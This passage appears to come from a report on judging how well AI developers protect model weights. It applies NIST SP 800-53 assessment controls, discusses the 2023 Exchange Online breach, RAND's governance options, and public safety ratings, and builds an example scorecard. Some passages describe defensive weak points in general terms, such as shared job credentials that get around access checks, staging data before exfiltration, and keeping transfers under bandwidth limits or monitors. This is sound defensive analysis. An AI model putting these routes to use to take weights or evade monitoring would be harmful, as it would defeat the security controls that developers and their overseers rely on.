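In a test, an assessor logs in as an ordinary researcher and tries to open a checkpoint, but the system blocks the attempt. The assessor then launches a small training job from the same login, and the job opens a checkpoint from another team's run because every job on the cluster uses the same powerful credential.

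Only the test revealed the fault with the jobs, because the policy, the list and the engineer had all described what people could do, and programs do nearly all the reading. AC-6(8) bars software from running with more privileges than the person who started it. The high baseline omits this control, which would have given the assessor a clear rule to apply. FedRAMP's *Access Control* applies it to "any software except software explicitly documented."

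How much the assessor tests matters as much as the method. If 3 of the 200 researchers' accounts can wrongly open checkpoints, an assessor who tries 40 accounts chosen at random has about a 49% chance of including at least one of the three. Trying all 200 accounts on all 50 checkpoints would take 10,000 attempts, which a script making one attempt per second would finish in less than three hours.

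### What happens to the findings

The assessment, authorization and monitoring (CA) family covers who carries out assessments and what the organization does with the results. The high baseline includes 14 of its controls and enhancements, which *CA - Assessment, Authorization, and Monitoring*, a copy of that part of the catalog, sets out. The main ones are:

- **CA-2 (assessments).** The organization assesses its controls as often as it decides to and writes a report. CA-2(1) requires independent assessors.
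- **CA-5 (plan of action and milestones).** It records each weakness, how it will fix it and by when.
- **CA-6 (authorization).** A senior official accepts the remaining risk and allows the system to operate.
- **CA-7 (continuous monitoring).** It chooses what to measure and how often, and responds to the results. CA-7(1) brings in independent assessors here too.
- **CA-8 (penetration testing).** Testers try to break into the systems it names, and CA-8(1) requires them to be independent.

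The moderate baseline includes all of these except CA-8 and CA-8(1), so a developer that rated its weights moderate would not have to conduct penetration testing.

In the example, the fault with the training jobs goes into the CA-5 plan, perhaps with a fix due in six months. The official can authorize the cluster under CA-6 in the meantime. An authorized system may therefore still have quite a few known faults, which the official has accepted.

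An organization can also meet the requirement for independent assessors with its own staff. NIST's discussion of CA-2(1) allows this if the assessors neither assess their own work nor report to the people who run the system, and the authorizing official decides how much independence is enough. Open Security Architecture's *CA-02 Control Assessments* reprints NIST's note that audits by outside bodies such as regulators fall outside CA-2. A private developer could therefore complete the whole assessment cycle without showing the results to anyone outside the company.

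The high baseline adds CA-2(2), which requires specialized assessments. The organization must choose at least one type from a list that includes insider threat assessments and data leakage tests, both of which are relevant to protecting weights. The list also includes performance and load testing, so a developer could comply by testing only how much customer traffic its servers can handle.

### Three claims about one control

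People often use "we have implemented the control" to cover three claims that need different evidence: that the control exists, that it operates, and that a particular attacker would fail.

| Claim | Evidence for the checkpoint store | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The control exists | The plan limits direct reads, and the storage system has access rules | Old accounts, or jobs that bypass the rules |
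| The control operates | Tests with real accounts and jobs, and a year of access records and reviews | An attacker may use a route that the control does not cover |
| A given attacker would fail | Skilled teams with that attacker's time, tools and access try to take a decoy checkpoint and do not succeed | The real attacker may have more time or better tools |

SP 800-53A mainly supports claims that a control exists and operates. It also covers the "desired outcome," but an assessor judges that outcome against the organization's security requirements, which need not include stopping a foreign intelligence agency. NIST describes assessment as an activity that gathers information and does not itself produce security.

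The claim about an attacker is the hardest to support because tests are much smaller than the operations they simulate. Ten testers working for three months put in 30 person-months. An OC4 operation on RAND's scale, with 100 people working for a year, puts in 1,200. If the testers fail, the developer has some evidence that it could stop criminal groups, but little evidence that it could stop an operation forty times as large as the test.

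### A breach of an authorized cloud service

In May 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft linked to China began reading email in Exchange Online, part of an office service that FedRAMP had authorized for federal use. The group broke into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US Secretary of Commerce, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts, investigated the breach and published its report in 2024.

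The intruders had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for its consumer accounts. They used it to forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in. According to the board, Microsoft had been replacing its consumer keys by hand and stopped in 2021 after an outage. It had no automatic alert for keys that were too old. A separate flaw let a consumer key sign tokens for business and government accounts.

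This case shows that one of the three claims can hold while another fails. Microsoft had a practice of replacing its keys but had stopped doing so two years earlier. Testing the login system with valid and invalid passwords would not have exposed the flaw, because a forged token looks like a successful login. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable, but it could not establish how the group had obtained the key, so nobody could say whether the company's other safeguards would stop the same attacker a second time.

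The State Department discovered the theft because one analyst team was monitoring the right log, using an alert that the department's own staff had written for unusual mailbox access. The authorization available to federal customers did not help detect it.

A weight cluster could fail in the same way. Suppose the key service for the example model's checkpoints also accepts credentials from an older research cluster that the assessors left out of scope. Every control on the assessed cluster could pass while an intruder with a credential from the older cluster gets the keys. The assessors should ask which outside systems the key service trusts and test credentials from each one.

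### Lessons from other industries

RAND researchers Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied how governments and industries get companies to meet security standards. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, they compared compliance regimes for nuclear plants, chemical facilities, the electric grid, health records, payment cards, federal cloud services and government contractors, and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

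They found four elements that an effective regime needs, and most of their evidence comes from cases where one was weak:

- **Leadership and capacity.** The number of investigators for US health privacy rules fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, and at one point there were only 60. The rules cover more than a million organizations.
- **Security requirements.** The Department of Homeland Security had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade, and some plants found it no longer relevant.
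- **Verification.** The Defense Department let contractors attest to their own compliance. When auditors checked a sample in 2019, some had not even set up multi-factor authentication. Many contractors now need an outside assessment to win work.
- **Enforcement.** The electric industry's own standards body could not compel companies to follow its rules until Congress gave it that power in 2005.

Some automated scanners that payment card businesses use to prove compliance missed known vulnerabilities, and a business could be certified despite serious weaknesses.

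There is good evidence on whether companies comply, but little on whether they are secure. Mitch and colleagues found so little public data on how well the regulated companies resisted attacks that they could not tell which regime protects best. An AI regime modeled on any of these regimes could provide good evidence that controls exist and operate without showing whether they would stop a thief.

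### RAND's options for AI developers

Mitch and colleagues do not recommend one design. They outline four, from mandatory to voluntary:

| Option | How outsiders would check | Who would be covered |
|---|---|---|
| Standards set by law | Inspections, audits and government penetration tests | All developers of high-risk models |
| Authorization for federal use, as an extension of FedRAMP | Outside assessors and regular scans | Developers that want federal agencies as customers |
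| Certification by an industry group | Outside auditors and regular scans | Developers that join |
| Self-regulation with government help | No common check, though developers could ask for government testers | Whoever takes part |

The legal option is the only one they rate as likely to defend against states, and it also places the heaviest burden on companies. In their sketch, a developer's duties depend on how much computation it used to train the model, and the strictest tier starts above 10²⁶ operations. If the example model's 24,000 accelerators each sustained 10¹⁵ operations per second for 90 days, training would take about 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations, which would put the developer in that tier. It would have to show how it prevents sophisticated state attackers from taking or altering weights, and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Teams from the National Security Agency or CISA could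 run the penetration tests. The developer might have 30 days to fix a critical fault that inspectors found and 90 days to fix a moderate one, whereas CA-5 lets it set its own dates.

Of the four options, the legal one would produce the best evidence about attackers, because the testers would be government professionals and the developer could not refuse. Its weak point is staffing. Someone has to judge whether the security plans are good enough, and the health regulator's experience shows what happens when too few people are available to do it. AI has an advantage here because, as Mitch and colleagues point out, there are so few frontier developers that a small expert team could know each one well.

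Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, reach a compatible view from legal theory. Specific rules are easier to enforce but go out of date and encourage box-ticking. They would start with broad principles, have regulators and outside experts closely monitor how developers meet them, and add detailed rules as knowledge improves. Their argument depends on regulators being better at judging a company's practices than at writing rules in advance. That seems right for weight security, where a fixed rule such as a limit on outgoing bandwidth would be wrong as soon as models changed size. But the approach fails if regulators don't hire people to judge those practices.

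### Who can ask for evidence now

Outsiders have only recently gained ways to request evidence from AI developers, and none of these yet tests whether a thief could steal the weights.

Illinois has gone furthest on audits. Its SB 315 provides for yearly audits of developers starting in 2028, so there are no results yet. Their usefulness for protecting weights will depend on their scope. An auditor who checks whether a company followed its own published safety policy can give a clean report to a company with a weak policy. If the auditor also has to test access to stored weights, the report will give much better evidence of whether the weights are protected.

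The White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September 2026 provides for an outside auditor. The accord is voluntary, so a company that dislikes an auditor's findings faces no legal penalty for ignoring them. Before relying on such an audit, a customer should ask who chose the auditor, which systems the audit covered and whether anyone outside the company will see the full report.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity protection. The European Commission has the legal power to demand documents and information and to fine a company that supplies incorrect information. It made information requests in August 2026. Such a request produces documents and written answers, so it supports only the examine method. That method can show that a control exists and, if the Commission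 asks for logs, give some idea of whether it operates.

As customers, federal agencies can demand evidence, but mostly about the systems that serve them. Mitch and colleagues note that developers can offer models to agencies through government-approved cloud services without applying the full set of controls to their own development environments, so an agency's assessor might never see the store with the fifty checkpoints.

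### Yearly assessment of a cluster that changes daily

Many of these schemes assume a check once a year or so. The example developer changes its training and serving code 5,000 times a year, or about 20 times each working day. A report that was accurate when written is about 100 changes out of date a week later.

Suppose each change has a one in a thousand chance of breaking a control, for instance by giving a job a credential it should not have, and nobody notices until the next assessment. The developer would then break about five controls a year, and each would stay broken for six months on average, so two or three would be broken at a typical moment. If an automatic check found each fault within a day, all controls would be working more than 98% of the time.

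The high baseline requires monitoring through CA-7 but lets the organization choose what to measure and how often, so a developer could check the permissions on its checkpoint store only once a year. It should instead run the 10,000-attempt access test every night and rerun the relevant checks whenever someone changes the storage or job software. NIST has made this easier by designing the current format of its assessment procedures to work better with automated tools and by offering the procedures as machine-readable files.

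Automated checks are best at showing that a control operates, because they replace one yearly sample with a continuous record. They find only the faults that someone thought to look for. A simple alert on the age of signing keys would have warned Microsoft about its 2016 key, but a check on the login system would have caught the token flaw only if an engineer had considered that a consumer key might open a government mailbox. In the checkpoint example, an interview revealed the shared emergency account, which a script would probably have accepted as a legitimate service account.

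The monitoring software has wide access and can stop working without anyone noticing. The developer should give it a narrow credential that lets it attempt to read checkpoints without ever receiving their contents. Once a week, staff should plant a fault, such as giving a test account permission to read a decoy checkpoint, and see whether the monitor reports it. An independent assessor should receive the results directly, including the failures, so that the team responsible for the cluster cannot quietly drop a check that keeps failing. Because the routine checks run every night, the yearly assessment can concentrate on interviews, unfamiliar routes to the weights, and tests by hired attackers.

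## Using the catalog to rate AI developers' security

AI developers keep most test results and monitoring records private, so customers, investors and journalists must judge a developer's security mainly from what it publishes. Several groups rate developers this way, but none appears to have published a full score of any developer against the high baseline. That would require evidence on 370 entries, and developers publish evidence on very few of them.

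### What the published ratings cover

The best-known rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, had seven experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. Each expert decided how much each indicator mattered, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

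No indicator measures how well a company protects its weights. The institute says it cannot assess this because companies rarely disclose it. It also surveyed the nine companies, and five answered, but the survey's four headings were whistleblowing, external testing, internal deployments and safety practices. A customer therefore cannot infer from Anthropic's C+ that its weights are safer than those of a company with a D.

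The non-profit SaferAI comes closer to rating developers' security. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' policies for managing catastrophic risks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria, some of which concern security against model theft.

Amazon scored highest, at 74%, for the security measures described in its policy. The policy has nearly three pages on security and names specific encryption standards and a key service certified at FIPS 140-2 Level 3. Microsoft scored 49%, Anthropic and OpenAI 40% each, Meta 10%, and xAI and the South Korean company Naver 0%. Anthropic lost marks because it described its ASL-2 measures in detail but gave only broad outcomes for the stricter ASL-3.

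A separate criterion covers whether a policy states how strong security must be once a model reaches a given capability. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, scored 90%, partly because its policy sets a goal of making theft highly unlikely, even by state-sponsored attackers. OpenAI scored 10%. SaferAI discloses that it helped G42 write its policy, which is a reason to read G42's score with some caution.

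These scores measure published commitments. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more than it publishes or less than it promises, and that their method cannot tell whether a safeguard is well designed. The ranking also changes with the evidence used. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta (21%) slightly above Google DeepMind (20%) overall, while AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also counts research and other documents, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

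The scores also go out of date. Stelling and colleagues assessed a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI has since updated its public ratings, most recently in July 2026.

### Estimates on RAND's scale

Other analysts estimate which of RAND's Security Levels a company has reached. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, did this for four companies in a 2025 blog post, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*. The companies had begun to say that their best models might help extremists make biological weapons, so their safety claims depended partly on nobody stealing the weights. He thought SL3 was the right level for those models because criminals who stole the weights might publish them.

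He judged the four companies as follows:

- **Anthropic** claimed to be protected against organized criminals and corporate spies. He thought that would be adequate if true, but doubted it because the company's standard excluded insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights.
- **OpenAI** said it had "sufficiently minimized" the risks but did not say which attackers it could stop. He guessed that it was slightly above SL2.
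- **Google DeepMind** said it had reached SL2. He believed this, but thought SL2 was too low.
- **xAI** said its security was sufficient to stop a "motivated non-state actor." He found this very implausible.

His objection to Anthropic's exclusion is good. Many outside attackers can take over an employee's account or computer, so a company that is vulnerable to many of its insiders is also vulnerable to anyone who can hack those insiders.

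Later estimates are a little higher. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter post from 2026, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3, in line with the anonymous sources in the *Financial Times* report. The companies may have improved, or the later analysts may have been more generous. None of these estimates comes from a published attempt to steal weights.

### What developers claim

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an analysis of twelve developers' policies by the AI evaluation organization METR, lists weight security as a common component. The commitments differ between policies. The table shows four of the policies, and its last column comes from Stelling and colleagues.

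| Developer | Standard it names | Models covered | Outside check described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ASL-3, its own standard, aimed at non-state attackers | Models that could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Planned independent audits |
| OpenAI | Its own security controls | Models it rates "High" in a risk category | Independent security audits |
| Google DeepMind | RAND's SL2+, SL3 or SL4 | Models that reach certain capabilities | None |
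| xAI | "Appropriate information security standards" | Not specified | None |

Anthropic's ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 belong to different scales, despite their similar names. In its April 2026 policy, Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections for models that could help with known types of weapon. The Future of Life Institute describes the policy's commitments as less ambitious than Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry.

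Google DeepMind's policy, also from April 2026, is the easiest to compare with other work. It recommends SL2+ for models that give significant help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. The company adopts RAND's goals and principles but not its lists of concrete measures. Google DeepMind has therefore not promised to meet the high baseline for its most capable models, even though RAND's SL4 list includes FedRAMP High.

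The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, also sets no fixed security level. Under Measure 6.1, each signatory defines a security goal that specifies which attackers its safeguards are meant to stop. Measure 6.2 requires safeguards that meet this goal, including ones that protect unreleased weights and guard against insider threats.

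Each signatory sets its own goal, much like an organization-defined parameter in SP 800-53. A company that names only criminal groups as threats has an easier task than one that names foreign intelligence agencies, and both could meet their goals. Anyone comparing two signatories should therefore ask for the text of each goal.

Developers also have a legal reason to be vague. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework. A company that promises "appropriate" security is harder to fine than one that promises to encrypt every checkpoint. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may create liability but argue that this is the accountability the policies are meant to provide.

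### Weighting controls by the attacks they stop

A rater using SP 800-53 directly has to decide how much weight to give each control. Counting them equally would give a policy document the same weight as a limit on outgoing data. FedRAMP and two academic researchers have each worked out ways to weight controls by the attacks they stop.

In FedRAMP's *Threat-Based Risk Profiling Methodology* (2022), experts scored the controls against ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalog of the techniques that real attackers use. The method has four main steps:

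1. The experts agree on common values for the organization-defined parameters, so that everyone is scoring the same safeguard.
2. They split each control into the parts that an assessor can check separately.
3. They rate how well each part protects against a technique, detects it and helps the organization respond. The ratings are limited, moderate or significant.
4. They give protection a weight of 0.4 and detection and response 0.3 each, add the results, and multiply the sum by a "heat map" value for the technique.

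If P, D and R are the three ratings and H is the heat map value, one part of a control scores

H × (0.4P + 0.3D + 0.3R)

against one technique, and FedRAMP adds up the scores over all the techniques. Suppose that limited, moderate and significant count as 1, 2 and 3, which are illustrative values. A safeguard that protects significantly, detects moderately and gives limited help with the response scores 0.4 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.1. If the heat map value is 5, its score against that technique is 10.5.

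FedRAMP's example is AC-2, account management. The parts of the control that act against attacks score 63.25, and the parts that only define or document something score 20.63, for a total of 83.88. An assessor can then rank the controls and concentrate on those above a chosen score.

The first step matters most for AI developers because their scores are comparable only if every developer fills in the blanks in the controls the same way.

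*An investigation of security controls and MITRE ATT&CK techniques* (Rahman and Williams, 2022) used a simpler measure, the number of techniques that each control helps to mitigate. It compared 298 controls from SP 800-53 with 188 techniques used by 669 known criminal groups and pieces of malware. Only 101 of the controls helped against any of the techniques, and 53 of the techniques had no matching control.

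They also identified 20 controls that together help against 134 techniques. All 20 are in the high baseline, so an organization that has properly adopted the baseline already has them. The 20 include access enforcement, least privilege and system monitoring. They don't include SC-28, which covers stored data, or any control from the audit, media protection or supply chain families.

Because of these omissions, a rater should be careful about applying the results to weights. The techniques come from attacks on ordinary companies, where a thief wants passwords or customer records and can send them out in moments. One technique with no matching control is staging, in which a thief gathers data in one place before sending it out, a natural step for someone stealing a model in 500 pieces.

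Rahman and Williams note that the mapping they used does not show whether a control stops a technique completely or only helps against it. They also leave out cost. FedRAMP relied partly on an earlier version of the same mapping, so agreement between its method and theirs is weaker evidence than it looks.

### A scorecard for one developer

The scorecard below applies the simpler method to Anthropic, using only its 2025 announcement that it had activated ASL-3 safeguards. It covers eight controls from earlier sections and uses three marks:

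- **Demonstrated** (2 points): an outsider has tested the safeguard on systems that hold weights and published the result.
- **Claimed** (1 point): the company names a specific safeguard.
- **Silent** (0 points): the company does neither. A general phrase such as "strong security" does not count.

The last column gives the number of attack techniques that Rahman and Williams matched to each control.

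| Control | Safeguard named | Mark | Techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| SI-4, system monitoring | None | Silent | 120 |
| AC-3, access enforcement | Two-party authorization for access to weights | Claimed | 91 |
| CM-7, least functionality | Only approved programs run on staff computers | Claimed | 85 |
| CA-7, continuous monitoring | None | Silent | 84 |
| AC-6, least privilege | None | Silent | 83 |
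| SI-7, integrity | None | Silent | 70 |
| SC-7, boundary protection | Limits on outgoing bandwidth | Claimed | 68 |
| MP-7, media use | None | Silent | 5 |

Anthropic scores 3 out of 16 points (19%) when all controls are weighted equally, and 244 out of 1,212 (20%) when each control is weighted by its number of techniques.

The two totals are close only because Anthropic's three claims fall near the middle of the range. Another developer with three claims would also score 19% with equal weights, but its weighted score would be 24% if the claims were for SI-4, AC-3 and CM-7, and 12% if they were for SI-7, SC-7 and MP-7.

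The scoring weights can also give more credit to weaker evidence. Suppose an outside laboratory tested Anthropic's bandwidth limit, found that copying the model weights would take a year, and published the result. The weighted score would rise from 20% to 26%. If Anthropic instead published one sentence naming a monitoring tool, the score would rise to 30%, even though that sentence would be far weaker evidence that the model weights are safe.

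The scoring weights have two further problems. First, a single technique can count toward several controls, so the eight figures add up to 606 even though the study covers only 188 techniques. Second, a company that names one safeguard gets credit for the whole control. For example, two-party authorization for model weights is a small part of access enforcement, but it earns credit for all 91 techniques.

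A rater could weight the controls better by counting how many attacks on AI model weights each one addresses. The count could use the 31 attacks that RAND wrote its SL3 controls to address.

The marks themselves depend on judgment. Anthropic's policy at the time listed compartmentalization among its ASL-2 measures, according to Stelling and colleagues. A generous rater could count that as a claim of least privilege, which would raise the weighted score to 27%. Anyone who publishes a scorecard should therefore quote the statement behind each mark, as SaferAI does, so that readers and the company can dispute the mark.

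### When silence is prudent

A developer could object that a scorecard gives it a lower rating for keeping security details secret. A thief who knows the exact bandwidth limit can plan a theft that stays below it, and one who knows which tools watch the network can practice evading them. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it has difficulty telling poor disclosure from poor practice.

This is a good reason to withhold settings, but not to withhold everything. A developer could reveal that its rule on service authentication covers every program that can read weights, and this would not help anyone break in. It could also name the firm that tested its safeguards and give the date and scope of the test. Google DeepMind's policy names a target security level for each capability without describing the company's defenses.

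For the rest, a developer could show its evidence to an independent assessor who publishes only the conclusions. The scorecard would then need another mark for controls checked in confidence. It should also list controls a company has said nothing about separately from those it is known to lack, because a company may have a control without disclosing it.

### Controls that a cloud provider supplies

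Developers that rent their clusters can also say that their cloud provider carries out many of the controls. The provider guards the building, destroys failed drives and runs the key service, so the developer may have little to announce. Amazon is both a cloud provider and a model developer, so it can describe its own infrastructure, which probably helped it get a high score from SaferAI.

A rater can give credit for these controls if the developer names the provider and the service it uses. But the credit should cover only the provider's part, because even a certified key service releases keys to whichever jobs the developer approves.

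### One gap that cancels the rest

The most serious objection is that any total can hide a critical gap. A developer that demonstrates seven of the eight controls would score 14 out of 16 points, or 88%. But if the missing control is SC-7 and nothing limits what a serving replica can send out, an intruder who takes over a replica can still steal the weights.

Raters can reduce this problem by scoring each route to the weights separately and reporting the weakest route next to the total. Anthropic's announcement describes safeguards against an employee acting alone who copies the weights and against an intruder who sends them out over the network. It describes none that would detect an altered weight file, so that route scores zero whatever the total.

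This helps only with routes that the rater has thought of. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorized group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026 through access that the company had given an outside contractor. The report concerns use of the model, not theft of its weights. But none of the eight controls in the scorecard covers contractors, so even a developer with a perfect score could have had this weakness. After each such incident, a rater should add the route to the scorecard and score every developer again.
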